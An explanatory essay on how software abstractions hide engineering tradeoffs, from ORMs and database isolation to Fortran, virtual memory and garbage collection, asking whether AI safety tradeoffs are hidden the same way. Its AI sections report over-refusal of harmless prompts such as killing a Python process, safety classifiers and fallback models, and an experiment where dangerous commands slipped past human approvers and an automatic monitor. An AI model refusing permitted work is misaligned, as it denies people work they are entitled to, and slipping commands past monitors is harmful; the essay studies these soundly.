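# Engineering limits that abstraction hid, and whether AI safety tradeoffs are being hidden the same way

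## What abstraction is and which decisions it takes over

In computing, an abstraction is an interface that lets a programmer use something without knowing how it works. An interface is the set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another, and the rules for what it returns. To save a file, for example, a program gives the operating system a name and the contents, without specifying which part of the disk to use. Programmers stack abstractions in layers. Each layer uses the interface of the layer below and offers an interface to the layer above.

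Every request leaves some details unspecified, and a lower layer has to fill them in. Some interfaces let the developer specify these details through settings. A default is the value or behaviour that applies when the developer doesn't choose one.

Abstraction in computing leaves information "hidden but not destroyed", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, which draws on work by Colburn and Shute. Some lower level must handle whatever a higher level ignores. For example, programmers do not need to know where in memory a variable sits, but the software that runs their program has to put it somewhere.

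That software usually has several options, because different mechanisms can carry out the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a screwdriver, which can be all metal or electric and still drive the screw. Two programs can likewise sort a list into the same order, one in a second and the other in an hour. So engineers separate what a program does from how fast, how reliably or how safely it does it. An abstraction works best when the two can be fully separated, so that the caller specifies the result and the lower layer can use any method to produce it.

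### One database request

Suppose a shop's staff page lists a hundred customers with their addresses. The developer writes a short Python loop that prints each customer's addresses. Python automatically determines where in memory the names and addresses go, so the developer doesn't have to decide.

The data are stored as rows in two database tables, and the database accepts queries in a language called SQL. The developer may never write any SQL, because an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents database rows as program objects, can write the queries. The documentation for Ruby on Rails, a web framework with a built-in ORM, describes the technique as a way to store and retrieve objects without writing SQL directly.

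Here the mapper decides when to fetch the addresses. SQLAlchemy, an ORM for Python, uses lazy loading by default, which leaves related rows in the database until the code accesses them. The staff page therefore sends one query for the customers and then one more for each customer's addresses, 101 in all. Programmers call this the N+1 problem. Eager loading instead fetches everything in one or two queries. A developer can change the page's speed by switching between these strategies. According to SQLAlchemy's *Relationship Loading Techniques*, the results stay identical and only the number of SQL statements changes.

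One layer down, the database has to handle other people using the shop at the same time. Its isolation level controls how far their changes can show up in the middle of this request. At the strictest level, Serializable, the outcome matches what would happen if transactions (groups of commands that succeed or fail together) ran one at a time, but the database has to monitor for conflicts and the application has to retry any transaction that fails. PostgreSQL defaults to a weaker level, Read Committed, under which each query sees whatever other people had committed before it began. Postgres Pro, a company that teaches PostgreSQL administration, calls this default a compromise between strictness and performance. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes the level as "fast and simple to use" and warns that it does not suffice for all cases.

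The manual gives an example in which a table has two rows, with counters at 9 and 10. One session adds 1 to both counters while another tries to delete every row whose counter equals 10. The second session deletes nothing, although a row with the value 10 exists both before and after the update. Its command skipped the row at 9, waited for the first session to finish updating the row at 10, and then found that row's counter at 11.

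So a setting chosen partly for speed can change what a program does, including what the mapper returns. Under Read Committed, each of the 101 queries gets a separate view of the data, so if a colleague edits records halfway through, the page can mix old and new data. A single joined query would avoid this by using one view throughout. The two approaches are therefore sure to give identical results only while nobody else is writing to the database.

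The last layer is the machine. A managed service is software that a cloud company runs and configures for its customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists eleven tasks in running a database in *What is Amazon Relational Database Service (Amazon RDS)?* A company with its own server does all eleven. If it rents a bare virtual server from AWS, AWS does three of them. With the managed database, AWS does ten, including making backups, installing software patches and looking after the operating system. The customer keeps "application optimization", which AWS says includes tuning queries, so the developer still has to deal with the 101 queries.

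### One AI request

A provider is the company that runs the model or service behind an interface. An AI API is an interface through which a program sends requests to a provider's model. A downstream developer builds a product on a provider's model or framework. For example, a downstream developer might build an assistant for a company's engineers, and an engineer might type, "Kill the Python process that is stuck on the test server."

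The application passes the sentence on and, like the shop's page, leaves memory to the programming language. The agent framework comes next. It is software that lets a model call tools in a loop and sets what the model may do without asking. A tool is any function the model can trigger, such as reading a file or running a command. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes frameworks such as LangChain as sets of programming abstractions for building agents, so the framework is a layer in the ordinary sense. It takes over the decision of whether the kill command runs at once or waits for a person to approve it. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, this depends on a permission mode, and Anthropic supplies a default for sessions in which nobody picks one. Developers can also write rules that approve particular tools in advance, or a callback,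 which is a function that Anthropic's framework calls before a tool runs.

The framework then calls the provider's API. A basic call contains little more than a model name, a length limit and the message. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if a safety check declines the request, the API still returns a successful response, with a field that marks the refusal. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss these refusals. The developer can also have flagged requests sent to a fallback model, which is usually less capable. If this option is set to "default", Anthropic chooses the model.

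The safety filter triggers all this. It is a classifier, separate from the main model, that blocks or flags requests or answers. Anthropic includes such classifiers in Claude Fable 5 and leaves them out of Claude Mythos 5, which shows the separation. The filter determines which requests are acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company deliberately made the filters on its Fable models broad, and they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the log of the stuck process contained attack code, the log alone could set off the filter.

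The model can still refuse a request that passes the filter. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses almost the same sentence, "How to kill a python process", as an example of a harmless prompt that safety-trained models reject because it resembles a violent one. Such refusals seem to come mostly from post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished text predictor how to answer people. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that refusal behaviour is more similar within a family of models, across sizes and generations, than between families. They compared only a few generations, so this is suggestive at best. Either way, the model's developer made the decision long before the engineer typed anything.

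### What a safety tradeoff is

A tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one good means getting less of another. In a safety tradeoff, one good is protection from harm, and the other is usually something the customer is paying for.

The most familiar case sets blocking harmful requests against refusing legitimate ones. For any single filter the exchange is direct: make it more sensitive and it catches more of both. Between models the exchange is much looser. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them small and by now old, and measured how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it went along with harmful ones. Some of their results on one benchmark:

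| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between refusals and harmful answers is −0.03, effectively zero. Llama and DeepSeek appear to trade one failure for the other, but Qwen does better than Llama on both, and Airavata does badly on both. The harm scores are less reliable than the refusal scores because the two AI judges that graded the answers agreed well about refusals and much less well about harm. Still, a gap as wide as the one between Qwen and Airavata is hard to attribute to grading. Downstream developers can count a model's refusals, but a high count is not evidence that the model is safer.

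Checking also takes time and money, because a classifier is itself a model that somebody has to run on every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one such system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs much less computation. A light check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. The new system flagged 0.05% of live traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single-stage classifier that the same team had built during development. Better engineering thus reduced both the added computation and the refusals, but didn't eliminate them. Anthropic also notes that when a model declines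 before producing any output and a fallback takes over, the user's wait for the first word includes the failed attempt.

The remaining example is the tradeoff between an agent's autonomy and human approval. An agent that asks before every command is slow, and Vorwerck, in *Running auto mode in production*, points out that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The evidence that asking makes the agent safer is poor. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone proves little, but Anthropic also ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands,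 while an automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. Even so, the gap is very large. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation does not make them safe, but he points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

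### Removed, moved or hidden

When an abstraction takes a limitation off a developer's hands, the limitation can meet one of three fates.

A limit is removed when it no longer binds anyone. Streaming a film involves no tape, so neither the viewer nor anyone at the streaming company has to rewind it.

When abstraction moves a decision, someone or something else makes it. A car with an automatic gearbox still needs different gears at different speeds, but the gearbox, rather than the driver, selects them.

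Hidden means that it still binds the person who no longer sees it. A phone can display ten thousand photographs while keeping the full-size originals on a distant server, and its owner finds out on a plane, with no connection. (Colburn and Shute use "hidden" more widely, for anything that a lower level handles out of sight. Much of that counts as moved here.)

In the shop, decisions about memory locations and software patches have moved, while the 101 queries are hidden. But the same lazy loading is harmless on a page that shows a single customer, because it makes only two queries. Whether a decision has moved or is hidden therefore depends on the use as well as the default, and the same setting can help one developer and cause problems for another. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when its users must sometimes understand what it was meant to hide.

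Safety decisions are harder to categorize. When a classifier replaces a person at the approval prompt, it takes over the checking and, according to Anthropic's figures, does it better. The 11% that gets through still affects the user, who is no longer checking. A developer can detect a fallback to another model, but only if their code reads the response field that names the model that answered.

In the shop, a developer with a slow page can time it, change the loading strategy in one line and, barring concurrent edits, get the same page faster. But a safety filter that blocks a harmless request or passes a harmful one changes the answer itself, and the developer can't compare it with the answer the opposite decision would have produced. The mistake may also hurt someone whom neither the developer nor the provider knows. Lower layers have been taking over performance decisions for decades.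 Some of those decisions went to people who manage them well, while others still cause trouble where they ended up. Do safety decisions turn out the same way when a lower layer takes them over?

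## Theories of when a hidden tradeoff gets noticed

### The case for hiding

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) makes the classic argument for letting a lower layer decide. Programmers at the time usually divided a program into modules (self-contained parts) by making each step in its flowchart a module. Parnas proposed that the designer instead list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each one to a module that hides it from the others.

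The paper's example is a small program that makes an index. It takes a list of lines, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the flowchart version, the modules read the lines straight from memory, so a programmer who wants to pack the characters differently has to edit every module. In the other version, a single module stores the lines and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word, so the same change affects only that module.

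A specialist can fix a problem in a lower layer once for everyone who builds on it. Ediger (2022) gives the example of server memory in *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated*. Where memory errors would be serious, companies install chips that correct them, and programmers working in higher layers don't have to change anything. Similarly, an AI provider that learns of a new attack can update its safety filter once for every product built on the model. Opening up a lower layer also has drawbacks. An engineer who worked on Microsoft Office points out on HackerNoon that once outsiders can reach a program's internal data, they can break rules that only the program's own code enforces, and its makers can no longer change the format freely.

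Parnas wanted the hiding to be so thorough that a user of the sorting module "could not detect when the alphabetization was actually done". That is harmless as long as the interface covers everything the user cares about, which here is the order of the lines. Parnas noted that it left out speed. Modules that constantly call one another can be much slower, so the paper proposed tools to merge them into efficient code. Compilers now do much of this merging automatically.

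### When performance shows through

Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, was also mainly worried about speed. In a conference talk, Kiczales (1994) described a programmer who needs to display a spreadsheet. A window system already provides boxes that people can click on and type in, so the programmer could build the spreadsheet out of a hundred small windows. The code would be short and correct, but probably too slow to use, because people who write window systems usually expect a few large windows and attach a lot of data to each. For some choices of this kind, every option suits certain programs and hurts others. The interface hides the choice from programmers but doesn't let them avoid its effects.

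Programmers usually get around the slow windows by drawing one big window, ruling lines across it and rewriting the code that handles clicks and typing by hand. Kiczales reported that one major database vendor attributed 35% of its product code to workarounds like this. Documenting the choice that made the windows slow would not have helped much, since a programmer can know why they are slow and still be unable to speed them up.

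The proposed remedy is a second, optional interface for adjusting how the module works. *Open Implementation Design Guidelines* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997) describes a module that stores sets of items. A programmer creating a set can specify that it will hold 10,000 items and that the program will mostly search it, and the module then picks a suitable storage method. A programmer who specifies nothing gets the default. The loading strategies in the shop's object-relational mapper are controls of this sort. With any such control, a programmer who describes the program wrongly can end up with something worse than the default.

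Designers also have to decide which controls to offer. In a 1992 paper quoted at length in Embedded Artistry's *Paper: Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering*, Kiczales proposed releasing a closed version first and adding controls where users complain. This works well for slow windows, which users notice, but badly for harms they never see. Developers will complain when a safety filter blocks their customers' harmless requests, but when it lets a harmful request through, the customer gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain.

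### Remote calls

In the early 1990s, many designers wanted a call to a program on another machine to look like a call within a single program. Developers would write the software before deciding which machine ran each part. In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Wyant and two other engineers at Sun Microsystems argued that this could not work.

The obvious difference between remote and local calls was delay, since a remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long. The standard reply was that hardware would catch up, as it had for earlier worries about efficiency. Waldo and colleagues accepted that engineers might one day hide the delay, but argued that the delay had "tended to mask the more irreconcilable differences", above all partial failure. When something breaks on a single machine, either everything stops or the operating system can identify what went wrong. On a network,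 one machine can fail while the rest carry on, and the caller cannot distinguish a dead machine from a broken cable.

They illustrate this with a program that sends jobs to a queue on another machine. Some requests time out, so the programmer makes the program retry until it succeeds. The timeouts disappear, but some jobs now run two, three or four times, because a few of the requests that seemed to fail had in fact arrived. These duplicates are much easier to miss than the timeouts were. A better-built queue can't solve this, because it can't tell a repeated request from a second, genuine one. The interface has to change so that every request carries an identifying number.

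People sometimes choose the visible failure when they understand the options. Sun's network file system, NFS, kept the interface designed for local files, which had no good way to report that a server was unreachable. Administrators could let programs receive unexpected errors, which sometimes corrupted files, or let the programs freeze until the server came back. Freezing was maddening, but according to Waldo and colleagues it became the almost universal choice. However, these administrators knew about the corruption, and the files at risk belonged to their own users.

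The same reasoning applies to AI APIs. However much a provider improves its filter, developers can react only to events that the interface reports. Anthropic's API reports refusals in a field, so developers can react to them. They could not react if a filter weakened an answer and the response did not mark the change.

### Is Spolsky's law refutable?

Joel Spolsky gave the problem its popular name in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 post on his blog, Joel on Software. The law states that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." For example, the internet protocol TCP resends lost data so that messages arrive complete and in order, but nothing arrives if the cable is cut, and everything is slow if the network is overloaded. Similarly, two logically equivalent SQL queries can differ in speed by a factor of thousands. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time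 working, but they don't save us time learning", because a programmer has to understand the lower layer to repair a leak.

The claim that all non-trivial abstractions leak "to some degree" is sound advice, but as the HackerNoon essay points out, it is hard to disprove. A defender can call any abstraction that doesn't leak trivial, and "to some degree" allows for almost anything. *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, raises a different objection. It treats an abstraction as a specification, which cannot fail. When something goes wrong, either the software has a bug because it doesn't meet the specification, or the programmer picked the wrong specification.

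The law is hard to refute with counterexamples. Brave New Geek's *abstraction considered harmful* calls loops "rock solid" because programmers who use them never have to think about the jump instructions underneath. A defender can reply that loops are trivial. That reply won't work for CompCert, an optimizing compiler that Ediger offers as an abstraction that does not leak. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and CompCert comes with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning, given correct definitions of the two languages. But a defender can then point to the program's running time, which the proof does not cover. Ediger notes that timing alone can reveal secrets in encryption software.

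Spolsky's law can't be refuted as worded. He never defines "non-trivial", so the law isn't quite true by definition, but its defenders can always choose a definition that saves it. It becomes testable once someone names the abstraction and the property in advance. For example, CompCert is a counterexample to the claim "Every optimizing compiler sometimes changes what a program does". The claim "Every optimizing compiler affects speed in ways that programmers sometimes need to understand" is probably true.

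The law also doesn't cover who notices a leak. Most of Spolsky's examples involve a slow program, a dead connection or code that won't compile, all of which get a programmer's attention. But in one, a file server goes down, the mail system can't find a user's forwarding instructions, and a few messages vanish, which the people waiting for them may never discover.

### Fairness and security

Some properties don't belong to any one module, and Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is one of them. Their main example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its makers might guarantee that, at given thresholds, the difference in how the software treats racial groups stays below some limit. Testing the software alone will not reveal whether that guarantee holds in practice, because a judge decides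 who goes to jail. If the judge follows the score only some of the time, the guarantee may fail, and if the judge overrides the score more often for one group, the guarantee may be worthless.

The right balance of errors also changes with the setting. When an employer screens résumés, wrongly passing a weak candidate leads to an extra interview. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling someone high-risk can keep that person in jail. Selbst and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat a fair classifier as a part they can move from one setting to another.

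This weakens the case for leaving decisions to specialists. A provider knows far more about its filter than a downstream developer does, but less about who will use the product and what happens to the answers. The paper concedes that nobody can model everything around a system, and that trying would defeat the purpose of abstraction. It suggests drawing the boundary around at least one technical part and one social part, such as the score and the judge.

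Their argument concerns fairness, but something similar happened with security in computer hardware. Modern processors save time by predicting what work a program will need and starting it early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain. In early 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that uses those traces to read secrets. Customers had benefited from the speed for years without seeing the security risk. As *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) puts it, the industry had been "trading security for performance and complexity all along and didn't know it".

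Like Waldo and colleagues on remote calls, *Spectre Attacks* (2018) proposes fixing the problem by changing the interface. The specification that hardware and software makers share would have to state what a processor may reveal. But *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) argues that manufacturers have no reason to pay for better protection, because buyers can't judge a defence against Spectre and so won't pay extra for one.

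### A model of who inspects

A simple model can put these arguments together. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. A developer is deciding whether to inspect a default. Let *q* be the chance that the default is wrong for her product, *L* the total loss if it is, *s* the share of that loss that she bears, and *c* the cost of inspecting. Assume that an inspection always finds the problem and that fixing it is free. She inspects if

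*q* × *L* × *s* > *c*

| | Performance default | Safety default |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is wrong (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Total loss if wrong (*L*) | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her share (*s*) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Her expected loss | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss to everyone | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of inspecting (*c*) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Does she inspect? | Yes | No |

She ignores the default with the larger expected total loss because inspecting it would cost her $2,000 and save her only $1,000. She would inspect it if she bore more than 20% of the loss, or if inspecting cost less than $1,000.

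Neglecting a default is sometimes reasonable. If the chance of a problem were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss to everyone would be $1,000, and a $2,000 inspection would be a waste. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes a similar point about ordinary computer users, who reasonably ignore much security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the losses it would prevent.

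In the model, hiding the decision can also be a good idea if the provider bears enough of the loss to have a reason to inspect the default. Suppose 1,000 developers use the same safety default, each with an expected total loss of $10,000, for a combined $10 million. A provider that bears just 1% of that expects to lose $100,000, so a $50,000 inspection is worth paying for. If it bears none of the loss, it has no financial reason to inspect, however many customers it has. The specialist's advantage therefore depends on liability, reputation or something else that makes the provider bear part of the loss.

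### Rare failures

So far the developer knows the odds. In practice she learns them largely from experience, and rare failures teach her very little. If a wrong default causes a failure with probability *p* each time someone uses the product, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 100, she has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.1%, and she would need roughly 69,000 uses to have an even chance of at least one failure. These figures also assume that she recognizes a failure when it happens, which is less likely if the harm falls on a stranger.

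A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence when failures are rare. If *p* is 1 in 100, as for the performance default, 100 uses without trouble should lower the chance that the default is wrong from 30% to about 14%. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, as for the safety default, the chance should stay at almost exactly 1%, so the clean record should give a developer almost no reassurance. A provider that handles a million uses should expect about ten of these failures, so it is much better placed to learn, provided that someone reports them.

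Insurance offers the closest evidence on how people handle such risks. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, observe that people often fail to insure against rare, large losses even at favourable prices. They suggest that the money or effort needed to find out the true probability can stop people from buying, which is the same idea as *c* in the model. In laboratory studies, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

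This evidence only partly supports the model. Many homeowners don't buy flood insurance, even though those without it usually bear much of the loss themselves. One explanation in the 1977 paper is that people ignore any risk below some threshold of probability. According to NSF's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), Kunreuther found that the price of insurance and the perceived likelihood of disaster had little effect on most people's decisions. Most people believed that a disaster would not happen to them, and interest in insurance rose after a flood or earthquake.

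The two accounts imply different remedies. In the inspection model, raising the developer's share of the loss from 10% to 30% raises her expected loss to $3,000, so she inspects. If she instead ignores all risks of 1% or less, making her liable has no effect until an accident makes her notice the risk. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias concludes that society should shift responsibility for catastrophic risks from individuals to firms. For AI, that would favour leaving safety decisions with providers and holding them responsible for the results.

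### What would refute the model

If the model is roughly right, developers will correct slow defaults more often than unsafe ones, even when the unsafe ones do more damage overall. They will inspect more when inspecting is easy or when they bear more of the loss. The model's sharpest prediction is that developers should be quick to notice when a safety filter blocks harmless requests, which drives away customers, and slow to notice when the same filter lets harmful requests through, which mostly hurts other people. Because both errors come from one filter, a difference in attention could not be due to some filters being easier to inspect than others.

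The model would be weakened if developers left costly slow queries in place for years while bearing the full cost themselves. Studies of code built on object-relational mappers can check this. It would also be weakened if developers kept an insecure default even when a warning and a one-line fix meant that checking took almost no effort, which experiments could test. Finally, it would be seriously weakened if developers who bear little of the loss regularly found unsafe defaults through routine checks, before any accident or outside researcher drew attention to them.

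## The historical record of five limits programmers stopped managing

Between the 1950s and the 2000s, programmers handed five jobs to lower layers: choosing machine instructions, fitting programs into memory, finding stored records, freeing memory and buying servers. Sceptics expected the automatic version of each to be too slow, wasteful or expensive. Programmers adopted the new layers anyway, but many of the problems that worried the sceptics still occur under particular conditions.

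### Machine instructions and registers

Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything in machine language or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. They chose every instruction and decided which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. IBM's 704 computer had only three index registers, which track positions in lists and tables, so a programmer working through several tables had to keep swapping the registers' contents.

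Fortran, which IBM released for the 704 in April 1957, let programmers write something close to ordinary formulas. Its compiler chose the instructions and registers. John Backus, who led the team, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that people expected little of it. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and their promoters had credited them with almost human understanding. Some of their waste went unnoticed because the machines spent most of their time on slow arithmetic routines. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware about ten times faster, "leaving inefficiencies nowhere to hide". Backus believed that if Fortran's programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, customers might reject it.

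So the team put most of its effort into the compiler. The compiler first translated each program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. Then it simulated running the program to estimate how often each part would execute. Finally, it fitted the program to the three real registers with as few transfers to and from memory as it could. The output often astonished the team. The same loop might produce no instructions in one program and many scattered ones in another.

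*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. The paper warns that a case history is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when its developers pick the case. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) offers better evidence, citing the records of a contract programming company where a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran. Users also reported that Fortran programs ran at about the same speed as handwritten ones. Backus was hardly neutral, but by then Fortran was producing more than half of the instructions for some 66 machines.

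The compiler itself was slow. According to *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964), it took about a minute to translate a program containing only the word STOP, and after that it produced about 100 instructions a minute. At General Motors' research laboratory, repeated compiling and testing was typically too expensive for programs of more than 300 to 400 statements, according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from a conference on the history of programming languages. Fortran II eased this by letting programmers compile a program in pieces. Backus wanted IBM to also offer a fast compiler for debugging that did no optimizing. IBM instead tried to serve both purposes with one compiler, which was slower than later fast compilers and produced worse code than Fortran II. Today's compilers usually have a switch for choosing between faster compilation and faster code.

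The team also left one decision visible. Its early design let programmers mix whole numbers and decimals in a formula, and the compiler would have added the conversions. The team dropped most of this because it thought users should know when a conversion was happening, and that the surest way to tell them was to make them write it.

Compiler developers now decide how machine instructions are chosen, and most programmers never think about it. Video decoder developers still write some assembly by hand. More worryingly, a compiler can remove an instruction that wipes a password from memory, because nothing later in the program reads that memory. The program's output stays the same, so ordinary tests won't reveal that the password is still there.

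### Fitting programs into memory

Early computers had a small, fast main memory and a larger, much slower store, usually a rotating magnetic drum. The processor could work only on what was in main memory. If a program didn't fit, the programmer split it into blocks and wrote extra instructions to swap them in and out, a technique called overlaying. Denning (1996), in *Before Memory Was Virtual*, gives the example of multiplying two tables of numbers, which takes six lines of textbook code. When the tables don't fit in memory, planning the swaps takes longer than writing the calculation. The program doubles or triples in length, and the plan suits only one size of memory.

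High-level languages such as Fortran made the problem worse. Denning's 1970 survey, *Virtual Memory*, explains that programmers wrote bigger programs and thought less about the machine, so it became harder to persuade them to plan good overlays.

By 1959 a team at the University of Manchester had a working alternative, virtual memory, for its Atlas computer. With virtual memory, the addresses in a program no longer correspond to fixed places in the machine. Hardware looks up the real location each time the program uses an address. If the data are not in main memory, the system pauses the program and fetches the page (a block of fixed size) that contains them. If memory is full, it first moves another page out. The programmer sees one very large memory.

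Some sceptics of virtual memory argued that programmers understood their own programs best and should stay in control of storage. Others feared that the machine would spend all its time moving pages. Sayre (1969), in *Is Automatic "Folding" of Programs Efficient Enough to Displace Manual?*, compared virtual memory with hand planning using measurements from an IBM research machine. According to Denning's survey, the programs under virtual memory took 1.21 times as long as hand-planned ones on average, with a range of 0.8 to 1.7. Virtual memory moved 6% fewer blocks, but a hand-planned program could keep calculating during a transfer. However, hand planning added 25% to 45% to the cost of producing a program.

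Denning later wrote that this study laid the debate to rest, though it did so only for programs that kept related data close together. Sayre found that without this care, programs could run far more slowly under virtual memory. The study concluded that the automatic system performed well enough "given some care in use". Programmers still had to know that swapping took place, even though they no longer had to plan it.

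The worst failure was thrashing, in which a computer spends nearly all its time moving pages. Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, explains it with a short formula. Let *m* be the chance that a program needs a page that isn't in memory, each time it uses an address. Let *T* be the time needed to fetch a page, counted in ordinary memory accesses. The share of time that the program spends on useful work is

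1 / (1 + *mT*)

For a fast drum, *T* was about 10,000. The program then does useful work 91% of the time if one access in 100,000 finds its page missing, but only 9% of the time if one in 1,000 does.

Suppose 19 identical programs just fill the memory, and each is working 91% of the time. An operator starts a twentieth, which takes equal space from each of the others. Every program is now missing a twentieth of its pages. If it uses all its pages equally, one access in 20 fails, and useful work falls to 0.2%. Real programs mostly use a few pages at a time, so they would slow down less. But the computers of the 1960s did collapse this way, which surprised their designers, and some people wanted to abandon paging.

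Denning's remedy was to track each program's working set, the pages it has used recently, and to run a program only when its whole working set fits in memory, making the others wait. Engineers had good approximations of this method by the late 1970s, almost two decades after the Manchester prototype.

Virtual memory moved the planning of memory use to the operating system and the hardware. Memory is still limited, but the limit stays hidden until too many programs compete for space.

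### Finding stored records

Large databases of the 1960s linked their records in trees or networks, and a program reached a record by following the links. According to IBM's *The relational database*, specialists often had to write an entire program to find one piece of information.

These programs were also fragile. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) gives the example of a database of parts, projects and the number of each part reserved for each project. A designer could file the projects under the parts, file the parts under the projects, or use one of three other layouts. A program that lists the parts for one project, if written for one of these layouts, fails on at least three of the other four. A company that rearranged its data to speed up one task could therefore break the programs that did other tasks.

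Codd proposed that users see only tables and ask for data by its content, not its location. His paper left open how a computer could answer such requests quickly. Supporters of the older databases doubted that software could choose a route through the data as well as a skilled programmer. Charles Bachman, who had designed one of the leading systems, titled his 1973 award lecture *The Programmer as Navigator*.

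Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues answered the doubters in 1979 with *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*, which describes the query optimizer of System R, an experimental IBM database. A query in SQL states which data the user wants. The optimizer considers different ways to get the data, such as reading a whole table or using an index, which works like the index of a book. It uses statistics about the data to estimate how much work each way would take, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. haiderzdbre notes in a database newsletter, *1979 Paper Still Running Your PostgreSQL Optimizer*, that the major SQL databases still use variations on this design.

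acolyer (2016), in a commentary with the same title as the IBM paper, credits it with showing that SQL-style languages need not lose any performance. That is true only when the estimates are good. University of Washington's *Lecture 9. Query optimization* asks students what the optimizer should do when it has no statistics for a table. System R guessed. If it had no useful information about a column, it assumed that one row in ten would match a given value.

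Optimizers can choose bad plans even when their statistics are accurate. Suppose that 1% of a shop's million customers live in a certain town, and the same 1% have the town's postcode. An optimizer that treats these facts as unrelated multiplies the percentages and estimates that 100 customers match both, when 10,000 do. A plan that suits 100 rows may be very slow for 10,000. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015), in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, tested PostgreSQL on queries that combine several tables. Its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases with one join between tables and 52% with three.

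A query can also slow down overnight without anyone changing the program, because the data have grown or the optimizer has new statistics. The optimizer now chooses how to run the query, and its mistakes stay hidden until something slows down, because the answer is correct however long it takes. Developers can have the database display the optimizer's plan, but those who use object-relational mappers may never see the query, so they have little reason to look at its plan.

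### Freeing memory

Virtual memory gives a program space but doesn't determine when the program has finished with it. In languages such as C, programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves. If they forget, the program gradually uses more memory. If they release a piece too early, the program may later read or overwrite data that now belongs to something else.

John McCarthy's language Lisp began reclaiming unused memory automatically around 1960, using a garbage collector. When memory runs out, the collector starts from the data the program is using directly and follows every link from there. Anything it can't reach is garbage, and the program can reuse that space.

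The obvious objection to garbage collection was speed, which McCarthy acknowledged in his 1960 paper on Lisp. He wrote that a collection took several seconds, so each one had to recover thousands of memory slots or the program would spend most of its time collecting, a problem much like thrashing. At an early demonstration, Lisp ran out of memory in front of an audience that had never heard of garbage collection. A teleprinter began slowly typing a message that the garbage collector had been called and that some interesting statistics would follow. McCarthy recalled that the audience was helpless with laughter and that the message took up the rest of the demonstration.

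Garbage collectors are far better now, but they still need spare memory to run fast. *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management* (Hertz and Berger, 2005) compared collectors with a simulated programmer who freed every object at a suitable moment. With five times as much memory as the program needed, the best collector was just as fast. With three times as much, programs ran 17% slower on average, and with twice as much, 70% slower. Developers who see only the speed may not notice how much extra memory it requires.

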